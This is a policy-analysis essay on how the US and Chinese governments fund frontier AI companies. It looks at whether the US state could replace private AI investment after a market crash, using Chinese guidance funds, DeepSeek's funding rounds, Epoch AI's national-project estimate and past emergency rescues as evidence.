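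Sanders wants the public to regulate AI companies through its ownership of them. His commission would vote its shares in the public interest, and he has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A commission that shared this aim might refuse to put more money into frontier AI after a crash, even with China close behind. But the same fund would pay households more when AI companies grew faster, so the commission's members would face their own conflict of interest. The Intel agreement avoids this conflict by making the government a passive owner, but then the government couldn't use its votes to make a developer more careful.

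Another model is the golden share that US Steel gave the government to win approval for its merger with the Japanese company Nippon Steel. A golden share carries special rights instead of a large part of the profits, and this one lets the government veto factory closures and some other decisions. The government could use one to stop a frontier developer from moving its models abroad or selling itself to a foreign state. A golden share would not bring the company any cash, but officials would also have no investment to protect if the company failed.

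## China: state funds for AI companies

Since 2005 China's government has invested far more in technology companies than the US government has, mostly through funds instead of direct deals like the US government's with Intel. It is therefore the government most likely to have already replaced private money on strategic grounds.

### How a guidance fund works

The Chinese state funds AI companies mainly through government guidance funds. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) defines these as public-private investment funds that aim to earn a profit and serve the government's industrial policy.

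Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into a guidance fund. The fund splits the money equally among five smaller funds, each run by a venture capital firm that has to find other investors. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, report that local governments expect private investors to put in two or three times as much as the guidance fund does. Each smaller fund would then have 600 to 800 million yuan. The venture capital firms use the money to buy shares in startups, often on condition that the startup invests in the city, and the investors are repaid when the startup lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it.

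A guidance fund can carry on without private investors, but the state is then mostly matching its own money. The city pays only a quarter to a third, and the other investors are often state-owned companies or state banks. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that officials call these investors' money "social capital". When national auditors checked 235 guidance funds in 2016, private capital made up only 15% of the money raised.

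### Announced totals and invested money

The best-known total is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that a national venture capital guidance fund is meant to mobilise. China's finance ministry and its state planning agency launched the fund in 2025 with 100 billion yuan. Wang explains in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that this 100 billion goes to three regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private firms typically run. The other 900 billion yuan has to come from local governments, state companies and private investors.

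The fund has ten years to invest and ten more to sell its holdings, according to the newsletter asiabits' *Beijing’s new VC blueprint*. If it reached its goal, it would invest about $14 billion a year, or 2% of what the four largest American hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. AI would share that money with chips, quantum computing and biotechnology.

Other Chinese totals are also smaller than they first appear. The table combines figures from Wang and from Wei and colleagues with figures from two Chinese news reports: 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) and 姚's *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (2026).

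| Fund | Announced | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, by 2021 | 10.18 trillion yuan | 26% of the funds had reached their target size; 34% had made at least one investment |
| National semiconductor fund, launched in 2014 and renewed in 2019 and 2024 | 687 billion yuan over three rounds | The first round raised 139 billion, above its target of 120 billion |
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Disclosed direct stakes worth about 3.4 billion, plus an undisclosed sum in the developer Moonshot |
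| National venture guidance fund, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | 100 billion from the central government; more than 25 deals signed |
| One Shenzhen technology fund, September 2026 | 2 billion yuan | 600 million in the first instalment |

The semiconductor fund has the best record, probably because it depended least on private investors. The finance ministry, a state development bank and the state tobacco company paid for much of the first round. This fund would keep operating in a crash. Its three rounds total about $98 billion, roughly a seventh of what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. The money goes to chip factories and equipment, not to training models. State companies are adding smaller sums. The insurer China Life, for example, planned a $737 million chip fund in July 2026 (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

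Some cities also give AI companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Local officials have encouraged data centres too. Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, although the national plan was to put the heaviest computing in western provinces, where power is cheap. Many of the resulting data centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Officials change posts every three to five years and want something to show for their time, so they have reason to support new data centres even if much of the capacity goes unused.

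### After private investors left

Private money left Chinese technology after 2021. Foreign venture investment fell to $3.7 billion in 2023, a tenth of its 2021 peak, according to South China Morning Post's *US dollars exit China's VC market*. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) found that Chinese funds investing in yuan had also pulled back.

The Chinese government caused part of the decline in private investment. In 2018 it restricted the investment products that had supplied much of the domestic money. In 2021 it fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, then forced the ride-hailing company DiDi out of the app stores just as it was listing in New York. American policy caused the rest. The United States threatened to delist Chinese companies over their audits, and in 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which took effect in January 2025.

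State investors' share of the capital committed in China's private-equity market then rose from just under 79% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2025, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The higher share alone doesn't show that state money replaced private money, because the state's share can rise even while the amount it commits falls. For example, if total commitments fell from 100 billion yuan to 50 billion and the state's part fell from 79 billion to 45 billion, its share would rise from 79% to 90%.

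State money seems to have partly replaced private venture capital in China. Venture investment there had been falling since 2021 and dropped 32% in 2024, to $33 billion, according to Groenewegen-Lau's *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*. In the same year, by Wang's figures, the state provided 82% of the new money going into venture funds, which sustained the market but did not restore it to its earlier size.

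The best evidence of state funds replacing private money comes from the trade war of 2018 and 2019, when the United States put tariffs on many Chinese manufactured goods. *Industrial policy in a new era* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2026) found that private capital withdrew overall, but state venture funds kept investing in the targeted industries. Startups badly exposed to the tariffs became more likely to get further money from the state, especially if they had a good record of innovation. Exposed startups also produced more patents if they were in places where state funds had already been active.

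The tariffs gave nobody reason to think Chinese machinery had stopped working, so a fund manager could treat the loss of private money as a temporary political problem. If investors left AI in a crash because they thought it couldn't earn back its costs, a state fund would have to decide whether they were right.

Governments also start fewer guidance funds when the economy slows. Beraja and colleagues count an average of 238 new state venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but 115 a year since 2019, partly because growth slowed and the rules tightened. Local governments finance many of these funds from taxes and land sales, which bring in less revenue in a downturn. Existing funds may still keep investing through a crash, as they did during the trade war.

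### Did state funds choose worse companies?

Beraja and colleagues traced $184 billion of state venture money into 9,623 Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. At the time of investment, companies that private funds chose had produced about three times as many major software products as those the state chose. Afterwards the state-funded companies grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% from a much lower base, but the privately funded companies still produced more in total.

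These results provide little evidence about frontier AI. The researchers identified AI companies by searching business registrations for words such as "robotics" and "big data", and found 1.4 million. A count of software products also gives a leading language model the same weight as a parking app.

Private investors have generally followed the state rather than being driven out by it. Of the AI companies that received both kinds of money, 71% received the state's first. The effect was stronger when a state fund picked the company directly than when the money came through another fund, so private investors seem to have valued the government's choice more than its money. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) also finds that state venture funds draw in private ones. It compares cities that a 2014 budget law pushed, to different degrees, from subsidies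 towards buying shares. Cities more affected by the law had fewer new companies, but those companies were larger and the cities produced more patents.

State funds may hurt industries that officials don't favour. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital* describes a study of 280 Chinese cities in which state funds increased early-stage investment but reduced the number of new companies overall, because so much money went to priority sectors that others were left short.

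The strongest private investors tend to avoid state money. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) reports an experiment in which the best-performing Chinese fund managers disliked government capital most, mainly because they expected political interference. An executive at a leading venture firm told Wei and colleagues that top firms can raise money elsewhere, so guidance funds often get weaker partners. In a crash, even the best firms might accept state money because they would have fewer alternatives.

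State money can also leave companies sooner than a fund's long horizon suggests. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, according to Wang. If the company misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a certain date, it has to buy back the investor's shares with interest. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable too. After a crash, many companies would miss their targets at once, and fund managers would have a reason to demand cash before their rivals did. A national fund with a 20-year horizon could then be supplying money while managers further down the chain were taking it out of the same companies.

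### Who pays for the leading Chinese labs

DeepSeek grew out of founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside investment until 2026. Its first funding round, that year, raised about 50 billion yuan, 2% of it from state investors. Liang put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek首轮融资或落地，梁文锋个人出资约200亿元*.

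By October 2026, DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and the state's share had jumped to 27%. 毕 (2026) relays the details from The Information, a technology news site, in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*. The telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each invested 2 to 8 billion yuan. DeepSeek doubled the round partway through, partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive in China and partly to protect itself in case an AI bubble burst.

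State money supplemented private investment in DeepSeek rather than filling a gap. DeepSeek had originally wanted about 50 billion yuan, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), and non-state investors alone provided about 77 billion. The state supplied about 19% of the money across both rounds.

Still, the second round shows how quickly Beijing could act if it wanted to. State-owned companies found about 28 billion yuan for a single developer within months, without needing a legislature to appropriate it. They may have expected a profit, as Tencent did. But in a crash, the same companies could invest for political reasons, which gives China's government an option that the American president lacks.

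The state can also gain influence with a small investment. In DeepSeek's first funding round, investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their voting rights and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The national AI fund was the only exception, although it contributed about 1 billion yuan, a tenth as much as Tencent.

Other leading labs also rely mainly on commercial money. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed company with large shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was worth $35 billion after a funding round in which the national AI fund took part. At that price the entire fund would buy only about a quarter of the company.

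Zhipu has had state investors for longer, but it and its rival MiniMax now also sell shares on the stock market. Both companies' shares have fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold as soon as they were allowed to. Stock-market funding is therefore no more reliable for Chinese developers than for American ones.

China's leaders have treated AI as a strategic technology since 2017, and they face fewer obstacles to spending than any American president. Yet they have left most of the cost of frontier models to founders, technology companies and shareholders. Strategic importance alone evidently doesn't make a government pay for something that private investors are willing to fund. If those investors left DeepSeek, the state would have to supply about four times what it has so far to replace their money.

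### Each country as the other's reason to spend

Chinese officials have tended to commit money after American advances or restrictions. Wang notes that the semiconductor fund's 2024 renewal followed the launch of ChatGPT, and that the national AI fund appeared days after the United States tightened its chip export controls in January 2025. Officials must have planned the AI fund before the new controls, but earlier controls had already given them the same reason to create it.

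Americans who want more public spending on AI point to China, as the US-China Commission did when it called for an AGI project. China's announced totals make their case look stronger than it is. Wei and colleagues illustrate the scale of China's guidance funds by comparing the funds' 2021 target of $1.52 trillion with the $158 billion that the US government spent on research that year. But the Chinese figure is a target built up over many years, and the same study found that about three-quarters of the funds had not met their targets. If Congress tried to match the announced total, it could end up spending money to keep up with Chinese investments that were never made.

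A crash in the United States would weaken some of Beijing's reasons to spend. China would have fewer American breakthroughs to match, and its labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. Chinese AI shares would probably fall too, and officials who already complain about waste would find more support. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the head of Baidu described Chinese companies' race to build similar models as a significant waste of computing power.

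China would still have other reasons to fund AI. As long as the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, China needs its own, whatever happens to OpenAI's investors. Beijing also wants AI in its factories and exports, with or without an American rival. And some officials would see a chance to overtake the United States while its companies were short of money.

China's electric-car industry suggests how Beijing might combine these aims. Subsidies helped about 500 companies start between 2015 and 2019, and some 400 closed after the government began to withdraw the subsidies. The survivors became very competitive, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. After an AI crash, Beijing could let most developers fail, keep paying for chips and have state companies buy into the few strongest labs. DeepSeek's second funding round would pay for only about 12 weeks of the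 computing that Anthropic has committed to buy over the next year, so Beijing could keep a lab of that size going for a small fraction of what American investors now spend.

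## Whether the US government could cover a shortfall

China's state-owned companies can put billions into a lab without a vote. The US government would need much larger sums, and a law to raise most of them. The yearly cost depends on three numbers. If private AI investment of *I* dollars a year falls by a share *d*, and the government replaces a share *k* of the loss, then:

yearly cost = *I* × *d* × *k*

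Suppose investors spend $100 billion a year and cut that by 60%. If the government replaced half of the $60 billion loss, it would pay $30 billion a year.

The latest figure for *I* comes from the October earnings reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital expenditure plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, with a midpoint of $730 billion. This is only a rough measure of American AI investment. It includes construction abroad and spending on other businesses, but leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and everything that developers spend on staff. In the third quarter, about $28 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent went to businesses other than its cloud.

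Nobody knows what *d* would be. American telecoms companies cut their capital spending by roughly half after the internet bubble burst in 2000. The hyperscalers might cut more slowly at first, because they have signed long contracts. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. But Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they have less of their own money to spend than a year ago. If investment fell by half, the loss would be $365 billion a year.

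### Three aims and their cost

The government could choose to replace only part of that loss, depending on what it wanted to save.

| Aim | Cost per year | *k* (share of the $365 billion loss) | Share of GDP | Share of the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one leading lab, OpenAI, running | $45 billion | 12% | 0.14% | 4% |
| Sustain one national training project | $244 billion | 67% | 0.8% | 23% |
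| Hold the four hyperscalers at their 2026 level | $365 billion | 100% | 1.1% | 34% |

The GDP shares use a GDP of about $32.3 trillion, the figure implied by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The defence shares use the $1.07 trillion bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended for fiscal 2027. Congress may settle on less. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expects a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

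OpenAI is the obvious case for the first row because it loses money fastest. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and $40 billion more next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Investors cover the difference, though less eagerly than before. The company has reportedly struggled to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

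The cost could be higher than $45 billion. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, so if customers cut their spending by a fifth, the government would have to provide another $10 billion. The estimate also assumes that Oracle and others keep building the data centres that OpenAI rents. If those companies couldn't borrow, the government would have to finance the data centres too.

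Anthropic would cost much less than OpenAI to keep at its present size. Its operating loss was $567 million in a quarter, compared with $13.5 billion at OpenAI (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, 2026). At that rate it would need about $2.3 billion a year. But Anthropic plans to grow very fast. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and it has promised to spend $70 billion over the next twelve months. A government could keep today's models available for a few billion dollars, but helping Anthropic keep pace with a rival would cost tens of billions.

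The amount in the third row rises as AI spending rises. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. If investors then withdrew half of that, replacing the loss would cost $500 billion a year, or about 1.5% of GDP.

### Epoch AI's national project

The $244 billion in the second row comes from a July 2025 study by Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group. They assumed that the US government would start a single AI project, pool private companies' computing power, and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes did at their peaks. They then estimated how large a model the project could train by the end of 2027.

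Their first method starts from the project's budget of $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it for hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys about 22 billion arithmetic operations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. They assumed the chips would train one model for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles their output. The training run would then total about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

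As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed the project would get nearly all of those chips. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known at the time. On the existing trend, companies would have reached that size about two years later.

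The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought electricity would be a smaller problem than chips, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Building enough capacity for the project would cost only about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

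Pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing as any single company has. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling provides about a year's growth, or half of the two-year gain.

Berg and Ho assumed that a project would have money and political support, and did not predict that one would happen. Their study is therefore evidence that the country could physically build such a project, not that Congress would pay for it. They also noted that the project might go more slowly because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, such a large buyer would push up prices, and researchers need time for smaller trial runs before attempting a huge one.

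In 2025, Berg and Ho expected all American buyers together to spend close to $244 billion a year on AI hardware. The four hyperscalers now plan to spend three times that on capital projects of all kinds, so a government project spending $244 billion a year would no longer put the United States far ahead of the private trend while the boom lasts. It would matter more after a crash, when it would be two-thirds as large as the hyperscalers' remaining capital spending.

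### Manhattan, Apollo and wartime borrowing

Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* puts peak-year spending on both the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at 0.4% of GDP. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Manhattan but 0.8% for Apollo, probably because it counts NASA's whole budget. At today's GDP, 0.4% is about $130 billion. Keeping OpenAI running would cost about a third of that amount, and replacing half of the hyperscalers' investment would cost nearly three times that amount.

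The American economy could bear any of these sums. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, which would be over $17 trillion today. Even the sum in the third row of the table is small by comparison.

But the two programmes had time to grow. President Kennedy asked Congress to send people to the Moon in 1961, and NASA's budget peaked five years later. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked more than two years after its full launch. In a crash, the government would have to pay close to the full amount in the first year, before developers dismissed their staff and cancelled their orders.

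### What Congress has provided so far

In normal times Congress has funded AI research on a much smaller scale. The 2021 national commission set a target of $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. That was meant to match federal spending on biomedical research, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, founded to continue its work. Spending had reached only $3.3 billion by fiscal 2025, a tenth of the target, and CSIS doubted that the target was still feasible while research budgets were shrinking.

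Even the full $32 billion would have been less than OpenAI expects to burn this year. To cover the three aims in the table, Congress would have to raise its spending from $3.3 billion by about 14, 74 and 111 times, respectively.

Part of the shortfall arises because Congress often authorises a programme in one law, which sets a spending ceiling, and later decides in a separate law how much to appropriate. SCSP found that many science agencies were getting less than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorised. If a future law authorised $50 billion a year for AI, Congress could likewise appropriate less.

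SCSP, the commission's successor, also ruled out replacing private investors, writing that federal investment "cannot and should not replace private capital". If even the strongest supporters of federal AI funding reject the idea, Congress would have no prepared plan to take up in a crash.

Still, ordinary research budgets are a poor guide to emergency spending, as Covid showed.

### Money that could move without a new law

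The president could take some steps while Congress was deciding, but each of his main options has a limit that would matter more in a crash.

The Defense Production Act gives government orders priority and lets agencies make loans, guarantee loans and commit to purchases to expand production needed for defence. Epoch AI notes that officials used the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. However, the money comes from a fund that Congress has to fill. Congress added $1 billion to it in March 2020, which would cover OpenAI's losses for about eight days.

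The Act might be more useful for pooling chips, because the government could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes doubts about whether this would work without the support of Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. In 2026 it ruled against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law, and the government has had to pay refunds. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate companies for any chips it took.

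In 2022 Congress let the Energy Department's loan office guarantee up to $250 billion of loans for energy infrastructure. This is the largest sum the government could readily use, but the office can lend only for energy projects, so it could finance a data centre's power plant but not its chips. It also needs a reasonable prospect of repayment. Its officials have been wary of risky borrowers since Solyndra, a solar company with a $535 million federal guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011 and caused a political scandal.

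Federal accounting rules reduce this capacity in a crash, when expected losses rise. An agency must set aside money for the losses it expects on each loan. With $1 billion set aside, it can lend $20 billion if it expects to lose 5 cents on the dollar, but only $2.5 billion if it expects to lose 40 cents. The borrower can sometimes pay this cost itself, but not if it has run out of cash.

**Existing contracts and defence funds.** The Pentagon could use up its options with AI companies and order more computing from its current budget. Congress usually lets it move a few billion dollars a year between accounts. The Pentagon also had unspent money from the 2025 budget law, which gave defence about $150 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that officials had committed only half of those funds almost a year after the law passed. But Congress set the money aside for particular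 purposes, such as ships and munitions. Money committed at that pace could also arrive too late for a developer with a cloud bill due next month.

A 1958 law lets the Pentagon change a contract in a struggling supplier's favour when national defence depends on that supplier. For large sums, the Pentagon must first notify Congress and observe a waiting period. The law applies only to companies the military already buys from.

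The Federal Reserve can create money to lend, so it doesn't need an appropriation. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress later restricted this power. Emergency lending now needs the Treasury's approval and must go through a programme open to many borrowers, and insolvent companies can't use it.

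A Fed programme could still help the stronger companies a lot. In March 2020 the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds, and private investors returned to the market before the Fed had bought any. A similar promise could help Google or Oracle keep borrowing. In the formula, this would lower *d*, the fall in private investment, and leave less for the government to replace. Such a promise would do little for OpenAI, which depends on selling shares to investors.

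### How fast Congress has acted in emergencies

For anything larger, the government would need Congress. It has sometimes moved very quickly.

| Rescue | Trigger | Decision | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, 2008 | Lehman's bankruptcy, 15 September | Law signed after 18 days | Up to $700 billion; first banks paid after six weeks |
| Car makers, 2008 | General Motors and Chrysler told Congress in mid-November that they were running out of cash | Senate blocked a bill; President Bush approved loans after a month | $17.4 billion at first, about $80 billion in the end |
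| Covid relief, 2020 | National emergency declared, 13 March | Law signed after 14 days | About $2.2 trillion; first small-business loans a week later |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | The need for a Covid vaccine | Launched two months after the emergency, with money Congress had already approved | About $10 billion at first, later about $18 billion |

The House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue by 228 to 205 on 29 September 2008. The Dow Jones index fell by about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised bill four days later. A falling stock market can therefore change votes, but members also feared for the wages that businesses pay through banks and the savings that households keep there. Few voters would go unpaid or lose their savings within days if OpenAI stopped training its next model.

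The car makers are a closer comparison, because they were large employers with products that people could buy elsewhere. Congress refused to help them. Bush then lent them money from the bank programme, relying on a loose definition of "financial institution" in the law. A president who already has a large fund can get around a reluctant Congress. If an AI crash damaged the banks and Congress created a new fund for them, officials could try to spend part of it on AI developers, which would be easier if the law defined eligible recipients loosely.

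General Motors and Chrysler both went through bankruptcy in 2009 with government money. The old shareholders of General Motors lost almost everything, but the factories kept running under new owners, including the government. A bankrupt AI lab's computers could keep running in the same way.

Operation Warp Speed is the best precedent for paying for a technology rather than a company. The government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, while Pfizer paid for its own research. It gave Moderna, a much smaller company, nearly $1 billion for development and trials. Regulators authorised the first vaccine seven months after the programme began. In an AI crash, a purchase promise like the one Pfizer received might suit Google, but OpenAI would need its costs paid in advance, as Moderna did.

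Officials could also tell when they had succeeded, because a vaccine either passed its trial or failed. A government that funded frontier AI to stay ahead of China would have no such clear endpoint, and might have to ask Congress for money every year.

None of these rescues depended mainly on rivalry with another country, though two smaller ones came closer. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a major weapons maker that had run into trouble with a civilian airliner. The guarantee came six months after Lockheed's engine supplier collapsed. Even with the security argument for saving a company that built missiles and military aircraft, the bill passed the Senate by only one vote and the House by three.

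In 2020 the Covid relief law set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses critical to national security. Many people expected the money to go to Boeing, but the Treasury wanted the option of taking shares in return, and Boeing instead sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors after the Fed had calmed the market. The Treasury lent less than $1 billion of the $17 billion, most of it to a trucking company. Hyperscalers would probably also take private money whenever they could get it, which would leave the government lending to the weakest borrowers.

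A developer would also need enough cash to last until government money arrived. The banks and the car makers both got their first government money about six weeks after their crisis began. OpenAI would burn about $5 billion in that time. The Pentagon might just be able to cover that by moving funds and paying early for computing it could use, if its lawyers agreed. It could not do the same for several developers at once.

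### Buying computers after a crash

A crash could make a state project much cheaper. After the telecoms bust, Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt with $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean state-backed company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. American officials treated the cables as a security matter, but they used their powers to keep out a Hong Kong bidder rather than buy the network themselves.

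Suppose a bankrupt developer's $10 billion data centre sells for $4 billion. At Stargate's price of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the centre would use around 200 megawatts. Its electricity would cost roughly $105 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, or about 1% of what the centre cost to build. If the government could buy everything in Epoch AI's three-year budget at the same 60% discount, the cost would fall from $732 billion to $293 billion, or about $98 billion a year, which is less than the Manhattan Project at its peak as a share of GDP.

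There may not be much equipment for sale. The hyperscalers own most of the chips, and they would sell them cheaply only if they were in desperate trouble themselves. Google and Meta might also bid for a failed rival's equipment and keep prices up.

Chips also age faster than cables. According to figures Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. In a $10 billion centre with the same split, the equipment would cost $6.5 billion and be worth about $4.3 billion after two years. A government that then paid $4 billion for the centre would get the equipment at a small discount and the building for nothing. But if Congress took another two years to agree, the equipment would have only two years of use left.

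In December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which were early hints of a glut. In the third quarter, however, prices for computers and related equipment were still rising at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026).

### Borrowing in a recession

The US government would have to borrow the money, and it already borrows heavily. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reports a fiscal 2026 deficit of $1.99 trillion and net interest costs of $1.05 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that publicly held debt has reached 100% of GDP. That ratio has been higher only in 1945 and 1946. The country entered the Second World War owing less than half its GDP, so Aschenbrenner's wartime comparison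 makes borrowing look easier than it would be now.

The AI spending alone would not change the government's finances much. Borrowing $365 billion a year would raise the deficit from 6.2% of GDP to about 7.3%. At the current interest rate of about 5%, five years of such borrowing would raise the yearly interest bill by about $91 billion, or nearly a tenth.

A recession accompanying the crash could add far more to the deficit. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Baker, an economist who considers the boom a bubble, thinks that stock gains, mostly from AI, also drove much of the growth in consumer spending. If investment and consumer spending both fell, tax revenue would fall and more people would claim benefits. In the last financial crisis, the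 deficit rose from about 3% of GDP in 2008 to nearly 10% in 2009. The same increase today would take it to about 13%, not counting anything the government spent to replace private investment in AI.

Interest rates might fall, which would make a shortfall easier for the government to cover. Investors usually buy government bonds in a panic, and the ten-year rate dropped from about 4% in the summer of 2008 to just over 2% by the end of that year. Many economists also attribute most of the recent one-point rise in long-term rates to AI borrowing, though Baker isn't convinced. About $10 trillion of federal debt falls due within a year. If the government could refinance it at rates one percentage point lower, it would save $100 billion a year, more than twice the cost of keeping OpenAI running.

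But inflation or worries about the debt could keep interest rates high, and new borrowing would then make existing debt more expensive to refinance. Even before the war with Iran pushed rates up, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the deficit to reach $3.1 trillion by 2036.

AI would also have to compete with other uses for whatever money Congress was willing to borrow. In a recession, members want spending that quickly creates jobs and income in their districts. Data centres do this poorly, because much of the money goes on imported chips and a finished centre employs few people. Unemployment benefits, by contrast, are mostly spent in local shops. An official who wanted $365 billion for AI would have to persuade Congress that staying ahead of China mattered more than helping the people the crash had put out of work.
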